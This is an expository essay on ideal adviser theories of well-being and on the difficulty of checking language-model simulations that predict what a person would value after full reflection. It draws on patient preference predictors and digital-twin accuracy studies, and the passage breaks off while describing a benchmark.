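# Checking predictions of what a person would value under ideal conditions

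## Ideal advisers, AI simulations of people, and why checking them is hard

According to ideal adviser theories in moral philosophy, something is good for a person if an improved version of them, fully informed and free of mistakes in reasoning, would want the actual person to have it. This improved version is the person's ideal adviser. A person's idealized preferences are the ones they would have without ignorance, errors or haste.

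The idea of an ideal adviser goes back at least to the nineteenth century, but for most of that time nobody could consult one, even badly. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have changed that. Researchers already use them to imitate particular living people, and a user can ask such an imitation what the real person would think after unlimited study and reflection. Getting an answer is easy, but checking it is much harder, because the idealized person it describes does not exist and nobody can ask them.

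### From actual desires to idealized ones

The simplest view of a person's good is that it consists in getting what they want. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, illustrate the standard problem with this view using someone who wants to drink from a glass because they think it holds water, when it holds bleach. Drinking it would satisfy the desire but injure the drinker. People can also lack desires that would be good for them to have. The philosopher David Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines never having tried pineapple and having no desire to eat it, though he would love it after one taste.

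Ideal adviser theorists keep a person's desires as the standard of what is good for them, rather than drawing up a list of things that are good for everybody. The economist John Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, held that the final test of what is good for someone can only be that person's own wants and preferences. The theorists therefore try to correct what those desires are based on. For example, the drinker wants water and would refuse the glass if they knew what was in it.

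Philosophers have stated this repair in several ways. In *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Henry Sidgwick says that a man's good on the whole is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw, and fully imagined, the consequences of every course open to him. Sidgwick includes the word "now" because some conduct changes what people want. A man may sink into a poor sort of life, be content with it and never regret it, so his lack of regret does not fully prove that he chose well.

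In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), Rawls starts from whole plans of life. Principles of rational choice rule out some plans but usually leave several. A person's good is set by the plan they would choose from these with full awareness of the relevant facts and after careful thought about the consequences. The blog summary *Rawls and Practical Reason* (2012) notes that nobody ever has full information. On Rawls's account, actual people therefore work with what they know and stop deliberating when the drawbacks of continuing would outweigh the benefits.

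Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences from their true preferences. Manifest preferences show in behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), gave the version that most resembles advice. He imagines giving an actual person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of A's own psychology, body, history and circumstances, along with unlimited powers of thought and imagination. He calls the resulting person A+, and identifies A's good with what A+ would want A to want.

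Each of these is an idealization procedure, meaning a stated way of improving a person's position for judging. Harsanyi's requires a calm state of mind, which Sidgwick's does not mention, and Railton's requires more self-knowledge than any human has had. Two procedures could therefore turn the same person into advisers who disagree.

### Why the adviser's own wants do not count

Railton's wording is deliberately roundabout. It avoids a problem with the simpler theory that a person's good is whatever their fully informed self would want. Muehlhauser and Williamson illustrate the problem with someone who wants to see a film and would benefit from looking up the session times. Their fully informed self already knows the times, so has no wish to look them up. The simpler theory therefore implies, absurdly, that looking up the times has no value for the filmgoer.

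An improved version of a person has different needs from the original, and the more thorough the improvement, the more their needs differ. The theory therefore has to be about what the improved person would want for the original, given the original's limits. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He does not know that he is dehydrated. Milk would make him worse, and clear fluids would help. Lonnie-Plus knows all this, and also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear fluids. He would want to want clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place. Lonnie-Plus is not thirsty himself, and his own taste in drinks is irrelevant.

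### Defining a person's good and finding it out

An ideal adviser can be used to define a person's good or to discover it. Harsanyi defines what is good for a person as whatever their corrected preferences pick out. Other writers use idealization to discover what is good for people, and leave open what goodness consists in.

The best-known proposal of that kind came from AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes a goal for a future superintelligent machine. In its example, a man named Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfill his request without helping him. Yudkowsky's machine would act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and only to the extent that different people's extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's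 *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia-style page, specifies that people would know everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments at its speed, and would understand themselves perfectly and have better self-control.

Muehlhauser and Williamson apply this to a single individual and call the result Personal CEV. They stress that it is a technique an AI could use to learn, with reasonable accuracy, what is of value to someone. A technique can be useful if it is right most of the time, whereas a definition has to give a clear and believable answer in every case, however strange. They sketch a technique in which a computer simulates many versions of the same person, developed from different starting times and along different paths, and lets some of them vote and trade with one another as a kind of parliament. This would be an odd definition of a person's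 good, but they think it is a promising way to get evidence about it.

Sobel describes the same distinction as one between desires that ground a person's good and desires that merely track it, and he reports an analogy from the philosopher David Enoch. People put fresh batteries in a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch tracks it better. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no reason to replace the batteries, or at least not that reason. Railton's view is somewhere between the two. On his account, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body and situation, and those facts explain Lonnie-Plus's wish.

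The dispute matters less than one might expect for anyone building an AI adviser. An AI that reports the ideal adviser's wishes wrongly will mislead the person who relies on it, whether those wishes constitute the person's good or only indicate it.

### How a language model simulates a person

A language model is a program trained to continue text. To simulate a person, a researcher gives the model material about them, such as a short profile, an interview transcript, or their answers to earlier questions. The researcher then asks a new question and instructs the model to answer as that person would. The model's answer is the prediction.

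In the best-known demonstration, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park, Carolyn Zou and colleagues built simulations of 1,052 real people from two-hour interviews about their lives. The simulations then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes. They matched the participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Park and colleagues have also built simulations from survey answers, alone or combined with the interviews. In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, Park likens the result to a good friend guessing how someone would reply. The model draws on the interview and whatever psychology and social science it learned in training.

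A model can be asked what a person thinks about immigration, for example, or what they would think about it after learning all the relevant facts and reflecting for as long as they liked. A model that answers the second question acts as a simulated adviser, predicting what that person's ideal adviser would say. The second question adds only a few words to the prompt, but it requires the model to predict much more: which facts the person would learn, which arguments they would meet, how they in particular would react, and what they would conclude. The interview is mainly evidence about their reactions, and even that evidence comes from someone who has not yet done the reflecting.

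In the forum post *Alignment: "Do what I would have wanted you to do"*, Oleg Trott suggested giving a very capable language model the goal of doing what a chosen person, "having considered this carefully for a while", would have wanted. A commenter objected that the model would instead produce the text most likely to follow that prompt. This hardly matters when the request is for a proof that there are infinitely many primes, since the likely text is also correct. But if the request is for blueprints of a working fusion power plant, the likely text is fiction because, the commenter wrote, nobody knows how to build one.

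The commenter was assuming a model trained only to predict text, and today's assistants have had a lot of further training. But a weaker form of the objection still holds. Further training can teach a model to be accurate where somebody has the right answers to train it on. Nobody has a record of what fully informed, fully reflective people think, so predicting a person's considered view is closer to the fusion plant example than to the primes example.

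*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless proposes a personal AI adviser called iSAGE, a language model adapted to one individual as a "digital ethical twin". The paper criticises earlier designs of artificial moral advisers for treating a person's values as fixed. Some of those designs give verdicts, some apply principles the user enters, and some use Socratic questioning. iSAGE would learn from material the person selects, such as written reflections, social media activity, answers to ethics questionnaires and conversations about dilemmas, and possibly from records of behaviour. It would infer the person's values as they change and help the person think about who they want to become. The system is hypothetical, and the paper describes its feasibility as uncertain.

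Even without purpose-built twins, people increasingly consult general-purpose chatbots about decisions in which their values conflict, according to *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026).

### Maya, and what a check would need

In an invented case, Maya eats meat most days and feels no unease about it. A simulated adviser, using a long interview with her and her questionnaire answers, predicts that after full reflection she would oppose factory farming and want to stop eating meat. How could anyone check that prediction?

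Asking Maya can't directly test the prediction, because she will say that she is fine with meat, and the prediction already allows for that. Lonnie can drink the clear fluids and see whether he feels better, but Maya has no symptom that would clear up if the adviser was right. Yudkowsky remarks that people do not have a display on the back of the neck that shows their volition. He adds that calling a process a volition extrapolator does not make it one, since the same label could be put on a program that models Fred as a potted plant and decodes the waving of his leaves. Harsanyi writes in a later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, that informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly.

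There is no ground truth for Maya's idealized preferences, meaning no independent record of the right answer against which to score a prediction. There never will be, because no one can give her all the facts and endless time. By contrast, a weather forecaster who predicts rain for Tuesday has such a record by Tuesday night, and Park and colleagues had one in the participants' own survey answers.

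One could move Maya part of the way towards ideal conditions and see how her values change, but Railton pointed out a problem with this in 1986. Giving people the information and abilities they need to correct their interests may disturb their psychology and so change what one hoped to measure. Even asking people about their preferences tends to affect their answers. In the experiment in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, participants discussed a real dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. Their reported value priorities shifted temporarily towards personal concerns, although the model was instructed only to act as a thinking partner. If Maya changed her mind after an hour with a chatbot, the cause could be her own reflection or the chatbot's influence.

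In measurement theory, reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is the degree to which it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too heavy every morning is reliable but not valid. Similarly, a simulated adviser could predict the same change of heart for Maya in a hundred runs out of a hundred and still be wrong.

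Good reasoning does not show that a prediction is correct either. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) includes a five-point scale for the logic of an AI's recommendation, including whether the reasons come from the input and support the conclusion. Graders must ask whether they would give the same score to equally good reasoning for a different moral stance. This is a sensible safeguard against bias, but it also means that well-argued cases for Maya giving up meat and for her continuing to eat it can both score five.

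The remaining option is to use proxies, which are observable evidence about a target nobody can observe. Researchers can test whether the simulation gets Maya's present opinions right, or whether it returns the same forecast on every run. They can give her, or people like her, a partial idealization (an improvement small enough to carry out, such as a briefing on farming, a strong argument or a weekend of discussion) and see whether the simulation predicted the effect. They can wait until she has thought about the question properly and ask whether she now endorses what the adviser said. They can also run the method on old surveys that followed the same people for years, to see whether it would have predicted how their views changed. All of these tests can be done with real people and real data, but each relies on some prior view about which changes in Maya would improve her judgment.

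## What a correct prediction would have to match

Suppose Maya is asked how much she wants to give up meat, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (more than almost anything). She would say 1 today, and the simulated adviser forecasts that she would say 8 after full reflection. Whether 8 is correct depends on which of three easily confused quantities it should equal.

The forecast could be about what Maya would say after a stated, finite procedure, such as a two-week course on farming with set readings, a farm visit and daily discussion. It could be about her ideal answer, the one she would give under fully ideal conditions. Or it could be about how good giving up meat would be for her, whatever she would say.

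Only the answer after the course can be observed, because Maya can take the course and somebody can write down the number she gives at the end. But some finite procedures, like reading everything ever published about animal minds, would take too long for anyone to finish. Maya can also take the course for the first time only once, so nobody will learn what she would have said if the farm visit had come before the readings.

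Nobody can observe her ideal answer, and it isn't clear what exactly that answer is. A commenter on Muehlhauser and Williamson's essay compared the problem to writing a chess program. A programmer can't use an instruction to make good moves, meaning wise and well-informed ones that won't later look like mistakes. A definition based on positions that a computer can verify as won is exact, so programmers know what they are approximating even though no computer can search every line of play. The commenter thought that ideal adviser theories come fairly close to this standard, because we can at least picture adding knowledge to a model of someone's decisions and running it for longer. That seems generous, since "all the relevant facts" and "no errors of reasoning" still sound closer to the vague instruction than to the exact definition.

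Someone could measure Maya's cholesterol or mood after a year without meat, but whether those measurements amount to what is good for her depends on a theory of well-being, which they can't supply. If her ideal preferences define her good, as Harsanyi held, a prediction has nothing further to match. If they are only evidence of it, the adviser could be wrong about what is good for her. Sobel described one way this might happen, which Muehlhauser and Williamson call the "better off dead" objection. An idealized person, used to enormous knowledge and mental power, might see their ordinary life much as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that it is not worth living even if the ordinary person is doing fine.

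### Two errors, one of them measurable

Say Maya takes the course and answers 6.5, and that her ideal answer, which nobody knows, is 4. The course might have spent days on slaughterhouse footage and an hour on what a change of diet would cost her. The forecast of 8 is then 4 points too high, and the error splits into two parts:

forecast − ideal answer = (forecast − answer after the course) + (answer after the course − ideal answer)

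8 − 4 = (8 − 6.5) + (6.5 − 4) = 1.5 + 2.5

The 1.5 is prediction error, the gap between the forecast and what Maya says after the stated procedure. The 2.5 is specification error, the gap between what she says after that procedure and what she would say after the right one. The equation holds for any numbers because it only subtracts the answer after the course and adds it back. But an experimenter sees only the 8 and the 6.5, so they can calculate only the prediction error.

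A better model could reduce the prediction error to zero and still give Maya advice that is 2.5 points from her ideal answer. A less accurate prediction can even be better advice, because the prediction error can partly cancel the gap between her answer after the course and her ideal answer. A rival adviser that forecast 4.5 would have a prediction error of 2 points after the course, so it would score worse than the adviser that forecast 8. Yet its forecast would be only half a point from her ideal answer, while the other would be 4 points away. Improving the simulation by its score on the course would therefore train it towards 6.5 rather than her ideal answer of 4.

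The measured part of the error would narrow down the total considerably if the unmeasured part had a known limit. If Maya's answer after the course were known to be within 1 point of the ideal answer, a forecast within 1.5 points of her answer would be at most 2.5 points from the ideal. No experiment on Maya can establish such a limit, because choosing the right procedure requires a theory of what improves a person's judgment.

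### One ideal answer or several

So far we have assumed that Maya has a single ideal answer. In 1994 Sobel challenged that assumption with an objection known as "too many voices". People's outlooks change over time, so idealizing the same person at different moments gives different advisers, who may disagree even though they all know everything there is to know. If we idealize Maya at 25, when she lives alone and volunteers at an animal shelter, the adviser might say 8. If we idealize her at 45, when most of her family life happens around her father's cooking, the adviser might say 3.

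Muehlhauser and Williamson find a problem with each of the obvious replies. Treating one moment as authoritative looks arbitrary. Combining the advisers requires a way to weigh their preferences against each other, which is the old problem of comparing two people's well-being, but within one person. Full information might bring all the advisers into agreement, but that is a substantial claim and needs its own defence.

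Another way to get a single verdict would be to give one adviser every relevant experience. Sobel thinks people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can spoil a person's ability to judge another fairly. He therefore considers an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. He doubts this would work, because suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it, so the adviser might judge it badly. The process might also drive the adviser insane.

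Muehlhauser and Williamson's parliament of simulated selves avoids the amnesia and returns one verdict. They admit that none of its members will have lived all the lives they are comparing, and that the choice of members matters. If most of the lives a person could lead would drive them mad, a random selection would produce "a vote by the mad". Someone checking a forecast would still have to decide who belongs in the parliament and how it votes, and a different set of members could give Maya a different ideal answer.

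Sobel's objection concerns improved selves, but a related problem arises with the ordinary self that an adviser starts from. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) imagines an AI adviser that tries to help people live better by their own standards. It keeps two models of its user, one of the person as they are now and one of the person they hope to become, and gives advice that narrows the gap between them. In his example, which is close to Maya's case, a traveller asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered.

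Hopes change too, and people's pictures of their better selves may be vague, romanticized or contradictory. Lang calls this difficulty the Anchoring Problem. The adviser can "drop anchor", holding the user to the values they started with, or "chase the horizon", updating to whatever they currently value or aspire to. If Maya resolves in January to eat less meat and has stopped caring by June, an adviser that drops anchor will treat this as a lapse, while one that chases the horizon will treat it as a change of mind. To choose well, the adviser has to distinguish weakness of will from a real change in values. Lang says this requires a theory of how values change and reliable signs that a change has gone wrong.

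Lang's remedy is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser questions the user about mismatches between their stated values, aspirations and behaviour. This may well improve the advice, but it weakens the test, because an adviser that has spent six months discussing meat with Maya has helped to produce the answer it will be scored against.

If there are several legitimate ideal answers, it is natural to treat the target as a distribution. Suppose that half of the reasonable ways of idealizing Maya end at 1 and half end at 7. A forecast of 4 would match the average but describe none of the idealized Mayas. A good forecast would give even odds on 1 and 7 and include a warning to Maya that thinking harder may not settle the matter. Lang borrows the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of a hard choice, in which neither option is better, no missing fact would decide between them, and the person has to make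 one worth choosing by committing to it. If Maya faces such a choice, there is no settled answer for an adviser to discover before she commits.

A predicted distribution is harder to check than a single predicted number. Maya takes the course once and gives one answer, and an answer of 7 does little to distinguish a forecast that gave 7 a 50% chance from one that gave it 95%. With hundreds of people, researchers can check whether about 70% of those given a 70% chance of wanting to stop eating meat after the course do want to. But a forecast that gives everyone the group's average rate would also pass that check, so passing does not show that the distribution predicted for Maya is right for her in particular. A spread of answers across repeated runs of the simulation does not show this either, because it may come from randomness in the model.

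### Predicting what patients would have wanted

Hospitals face a similar problem when a patient is unconscious or has advanced dementia and somebody else has to decide about treatment. Under the usual standard, called substituted judgment, this surrogate (often a spouse or an adult child) should choose what the patient would choose if they were able to.

In *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* (2014), Rid and Wendler asked whether hospitals could feasibly use a "patient preference predictor", which would infer a patient's wishes from surveys of demographically similar people. Critics replied that relying on group statistics does not respect the individual. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) therefore proposed a language model trained further on the patient's own material, such as earlier treatment decisions. According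 to *Patient preference predictors revisited*, no clinic had adopted any such predictor 18 years after the original proposal.

Much of the debate is about how anyone would know that the predictions were right. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend the personalized predictor but concede that its accuracy may be impossible to demonstrate to everyone's satisfaction. They give four reasons:

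- There may be no record of what the patient wanted, or of how they thought about the issue, before they lost capacity.
- The patient cannot confirm the answer now.
- If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, or if the patient never regains capacity, nobody can ask afterwards.
- If the patient does recover, what they say then may differ from what they would have said before. Serious illness can change people so much that in some cases it is doubtful whether this is the same person.

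As Earp and colleagues point out, all four apply equally to the judgment of a husband, a doctor or an algorithm. So they suggest comparing the methods on people who can still answer. Researchers describe a medical situation to healthy volunteers, record what they would want, and see how well relatives and algorithms guess it. Where possible, researchers should also study people close to losing capacity. They would make the prediction from earlier data only, then compare it with what the person says shortly before losing capacity and, if the person recovers, afterwards.

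Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, tested predictions on people who could still say what they wanted. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a large European survey of ageing to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another added the kind of information found in health records, and a personalized model added richer information about individual preferences. They scored the models by fivefold cross-validation, which means dividing the data into five parts, training on four, predicting the fifth, and repeating until every part has been predicted. The best mean accuracy was 70.6%.

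All three models beat the participants' own partners. The hosts of Code & Cure's podcast episode on the study, *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, put the partners' accuracy at around 58% and mention that a fair number of the roughly 800 partners said they did not know. Starke and colleagues describe their result as similar to or better than typical published estimates for surrogates, so human surrogates probably get about three in ten of these questions wrong, or more. An older language model, GPT-4, did about as well on a different task. In Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 was given a sample of each patient's choices and predicted others with 70.5% accuracy.

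The best model's score of 70.6% is easier to judge against a rule that predicts "yes" for everybody. In other analyses of the Swiss survey, *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) reports that 65.2% of respondents wanted CPR, and *Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life* reports 58.6%. These samples are not identical to the one that Starke and colleagues used, but if the shares were similar there, the rule would score around 60 to 65%, which is higher than the partners and 5 to 12 points below the best model.

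### Stated wishes and informed ones

For anyone interested in ideal advisers, a bigger problem with the 70.6% is that the answers used as ground truth came mostly from people who were badly mistaken about survival after CPR. In Switzerland, fewer than 8% of 70-year-olds who receive CPR outside a hospital survive to be discharged. Meier and colleagues gave respondents four ranges to choose from, and only 9.3% picked the correct one, 0 to 25%. After adjustment for health and social background, those who picked it were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR. A model that predicted these answers perfectly would therefore reproduce wishes that rest partly on a false belief, which idealization is meant to remove.

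That comparison can't show that learning the odds changes people's minds, because well-informed people may differ in other ways. A randomized trial gives better evidence. Becker, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *A Randomized Trial of Shared Decision-Making in Code Status Discussions*, assigned 206 junior doctors in six Swiss hospitals either to general communication training or to training in shared decision-making, with a checklist and a visual guide to realistic outcomes of CPR. The doctors then discussed resuscitation with 2,663 newly admitted patients. In the shared decision-making group, 50.0% of patients chose not to be resuscitated, compared with 37.2% in the other group.

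So for at least about 13 patients in 100, the answer depended on which kind of conversation they had. A predictor that matched every answer given under usual care would be wrong about at least that many of the answers given after the fuller discussion. This is about as close as one can get to seeing specification error in real data, but it is still a difference between two procedures that people carried out, and nobody knows how far either is from the ideal. The fuller discussion seems better, since patients who had it knew more about resuscitation and felt less uncertain about their decision. They also reported slightly more pressure, 0.7 against 0.4 on a ten-point scale.

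Even describing scenarios to people can change their answers. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 participants trained an AI agent to make care decisions for them by working through five medical scenarios, and 9 of them revised at least one stated preference. The sample is very small, but it suggests that the hypothetical questions in the stand-in tests help shape the patient's preferences as well as record them.

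### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues against the personalized predictor, or P4. Marchegiani says that its output should be close to what the patient would have chosen and should rest on evidence about that patient's own values. If the patient's emails, posts and records contain such evidence, the family and doctors would do better to read it directly, because training a model on it strips away who the patient was talking to, when, and whether they were joking. If there is no such evidence, the model will still produce a fluent answer, based on general patterns. It might have learned, say, that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. Such a guess could be correct, but it would not be based on the patient's values, and the model's imitation of the patient's voice would hide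 that.

Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that finds the patient's relevant statements and shows them word for word, with date and context, for the family and doctors to interpret. This is more transparent, but it leaves interpretation partly to relatives, whose poor guesses were a major reason for building predictors. Better evidence might improve their guesses, and an experiment like the Swiss one could test this by letting some partners use the search tool before they answer.

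A model can score well on average while capturing very little about any particular person. According to Code & Cure, basic facts such as age and sex influenced the Swiss models' predictions more than the participants' personal values did.

None of Maya's emails records the view she would hold after ideal reflection, so no search tool could retrieve it. The simulated adviser always has to go beyond its evidence, and it will sound just as much like Maya when it has no basis for its answer as when it has one.

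Predictions about patients are much easier to check in this respect. A correct one matches a preference the patient once held, or at least what they would have said if asked the week before the accident. People put these preferences in writing or tell their doctors, and researchers can record the answers of thousands of others who are still well. Neither Maya nor anyone else has ever been ideally informed, so there are no comparable answers to check a prediction about her against.

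The patient case keeps this advantage only while the aim is to predict what the patient would have chosen. Earp and colleagues, responding to a critic named Schwan, reject that aim. They want the predictor to identify the treatment that best fits the patient's deeper values, even where fear or weakness of will would have led the patient to choose differently. Their example is someone with a morbid fear of needles who would have refused intravenous drugs. Their aim is sensible, but it is a small idealization. A refusal that the patient honestly recorded a week earlier would no longer count as the right answer, so a test that scored predictions against it would mark the better prediction wrong.

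## Accuracy about the person's present preferences

The simplest test of a simulated adviser measures how well it predicts a person's present preferences, without any idealization. Researchers withhold some of the person's answers, have the simulation predict them, and count the matches. Maya currently rates her wish to give up meat at 1 out of 10, so a simulation that has not seen that answer should predict a number close to 1.

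A simulation that gets a person's present preferences wrong seems unfit for anything harder. If the simulated Maya already feels guilty about every meal and would say 6, the model might correctly work out what such a woman would conclude after reflection, but its prediction would be about someone other than Maya.

Some mistakes about the present are harmless, though. Suppose Maya believes that most laying hens live outdoors, while the simulated Maya has no view on the matter. Full information would remove this error by giving them the same true belief. Errors would also stop mattering if every fully informed person came to oppose factory farming, but then nobody would need a simulation of Maya in particular. The simulation has to be right about whatever survives the idealization and shapes its result, such as what she cares about and how she responds to evidence. In principle, a model could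 be a useful adviser if it predicted her lasting values well, even if it predicted her passing opinions poorly. The interview-based simulations of about 1,000 Americans give some idea of whether actual models fit this pattern.

### What the 85% figure means

In the original version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, the simulations matched their human counterparts' answers on 68.85% of 177 survey questions. When the participants answered again two weeks later, they repeated 81.25% of their answers. Dividing 68.85 by 81.25, to allow for questions that people answer inconsistently, gives the 85%.

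The newest version uses a more recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, and drops 27 questions that were too similar to questions in the interview. On the remaining 150 questions, simulations built from the interview matched 69.4% of answers. Simulations also given the person's answers to other survey questions matched 72.8%, and participants matched their own answers 79.5% of the time.

These scores look less impressive compared with the score of a rule that gives every participant the most common answer in the sample. Park and colleagues report that rule's score on 132 of the questions. The right-hand column below shows each score divided by the participants' own 78.8%, which is how the 85% figure was calculated.

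| Source of the prediction | Answers matched | Relative to participants' own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 57.2% | 73% |
| Simulation from demographics only | 58.6% | 74% |
| Simulation from the interview | 68.2% | 87% |
| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 71.8% | 91% |
| The participants, two weeks later | 78.8% | 100% |

A rule that uses no information about individuals already scores 73% on this scale, so 85% is much less impressive than it sounds. The simulations still capture a good deal about individuals. Using the interview, a simulation closes about half of the gap between that rule's score and the participants' own consistency, and using the interview and survey answers together, it closes about two thirds.

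To test whether the simulations predicted lasting attitudes better, Park and colleagues sorted 121 questions into three groups by earlier estimates of how stable people's underlying answers are over two years. The simulations with the most data matched 74.7% of answers in the most stable group and 68.8% in the least stable. But participants' own answers were also more consistent in the most stable group (81.7% against 74.6%), and relative to that consistency the simulations did equally well in both groups. This gives no sign that the simulations are especially good at predicting lasting values, though stability is only a rough measure of depth, since people can keep a trivial habit for decades.

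The results by topic are more worrying. Park and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Simulations built from the interview scored 0.46 on facts and behaviours but only 0.27 on social and moral attitudes. Adding survey answers raised the score on social and moral attitudes to 0.40, well below the participants' own 0.62. A simulation of Maya is therefore likely to be more accurate about her circumstances than about her moral views, even though an ideal adviser needs the moral views more.

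Participants also played five economic games for real money, including one in which they decided how much to share with another player. None of the simulations predicted their choices more closely than guessing the average choice. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

### New questions and generic answers

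A broader test gave worse results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested "digital twins", a common term for language models set up to imitate particular people. They made each twin by giving GPT-4.1 one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share an article or apply for a job.

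Peng and colleagues scored accuracy as one minus the average gap between a person's answers and their twin's, measured as a fraction of the scale's range. If Maya answers 5 on a seven-point scale and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. They also calculated the correlation across people, which is high when people who gave higher answers tend to have twins who did too.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
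|---|---|---|
| More than 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

So the 500 answers barely improved accuracy, but they helped more with telling people apart. Suppose two people would answer 2 and 4. Twins that answer 3 and 3 are each off by one point. Twins that answer 3 and 5 are also each off by one point, but they put the two people in the right order. That helps a researcher who wants to know who is more likely to buy a product, but it helps Maya less, because she wants advice for herself and not her place in a ranking.

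The twins' answers were also closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person (an average gap of 0.175 of the scale) than to the person's own (0.252). Park and colleagues found the reverse in their newest simulations, where those with the most data agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. The newer model may explain part of the difference, although Peng and colleagues tried several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, with modest results. The questions also differed, since Park and colleagues partly predicted survey answers from other answers to the same survey, while many of the studies by Peng and colleagues used new material. Predicting what Maya would want after full reflection goes further beyond the data than either project did, so the weaker result from Peng and colleagues is probably the better guide.

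Peng and colleagues also found that the twins were too well informed and too rational. On questions with a correct answer, they tended to show perfect knowledge where the people did not. Although an ideal adviser is supposed to be well informed, a model has to represent Maya's ignorance before it can predict what learning would change. If the model simulates Maya as already knowing everything that happens on factory farms, and she reports on her questionnaire that she eats meat without unease, it may infer that such knowledge doesn't affect her.

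### Predicting people in general

A model can predict a person's choices fairly well just from what most people want. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, showed about 2,900 Americans pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories varied in income, length of life, hardship at work and much else. GPT-5.4 chose one life from each of the same pairs.

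Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time (a correlation of 0.22). GPT-5.4 agreed with people about 66% of the time when it answered directly (0.33) and about 68% when it reasoned first (0.36). Its choice was therefore a better predictor of a stranger's choice than another person's choice was.

Yet the model knew nothing about the stranger except that they were an adult living in the United States. It could win because people differ from one another and sometimes choose carelessly, while the model mostly picks the majority's favourite. Suppose 70% of people choose life A. Two people picked at random agree if both choose A or both choose B, which happens with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A predictor that always names A is right 70% of the time. In general, if a share p choose the more popular life, the advantage of always naming it over asking another person is

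p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is positive whenever p is between a half and 1, so predicting the majority's choice is more accurate than asking another person on any unevenly divided question. But it is wrong about everyone in the minority, which will include Maya if she has unusual values.

Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's true preference in 86 to 92% of pairs. They also gave it information about each respondent, including age, gender, family situation and answers to eight questions on attitudes such as willingness to take risks. This changed the model's choices but didn't bring them closer to the respondents' overall. The correlation between the two rose from 0.33 to 0.36 when the model answered directly and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 when it reasoned first. Abdel Haq and colleagues accept that they cannot establish whether a model can reveal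 the preferences of specific individuals.

Researchers can separate knowledge of one person from knowledge of people in general by using a baseline without personal data. They ask the same model the same question after removing everything about the person, and count only the improvement over that score as knowledge of the individual. If the model also predicts without any data about Maya that she would put her wish to give up meat at 1, a correct prediction based on her two-hour interview is very little evidence of knowledge about her in particular. In the digital-twin studies, accuracy improved by 0.014 over this baseline.

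*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger improvement on a narrower task. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies, and language models then predicted each annotator's verdicts from up to eight of that person's earlier ones. Accuracy rose by up to 9.9 percentage points over the same models without personal examples, but that was the best result among many combinations of models and prompts, and the sample was small. The largest gains came from adding the annotators' explanations of their earlier verdicts. If this holds more widely, Maya's reasons for eating meat would help a simulated adviser more than a longer record of her meals would.

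### When a value and a habit come apart

A model can predict a person's choices correctly and still have the wrong explanation for them. Suppose Maya always picks her father's lamb stew over a restaurant's vegetarian curry. She may be choosing meat or family tradition, and every choice so far fits both explanations. The two explanations would predict different choices only if something changed, such as her father starting to cook lentils.

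Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, built a test around this kind of ambiguity. It works in four steps:

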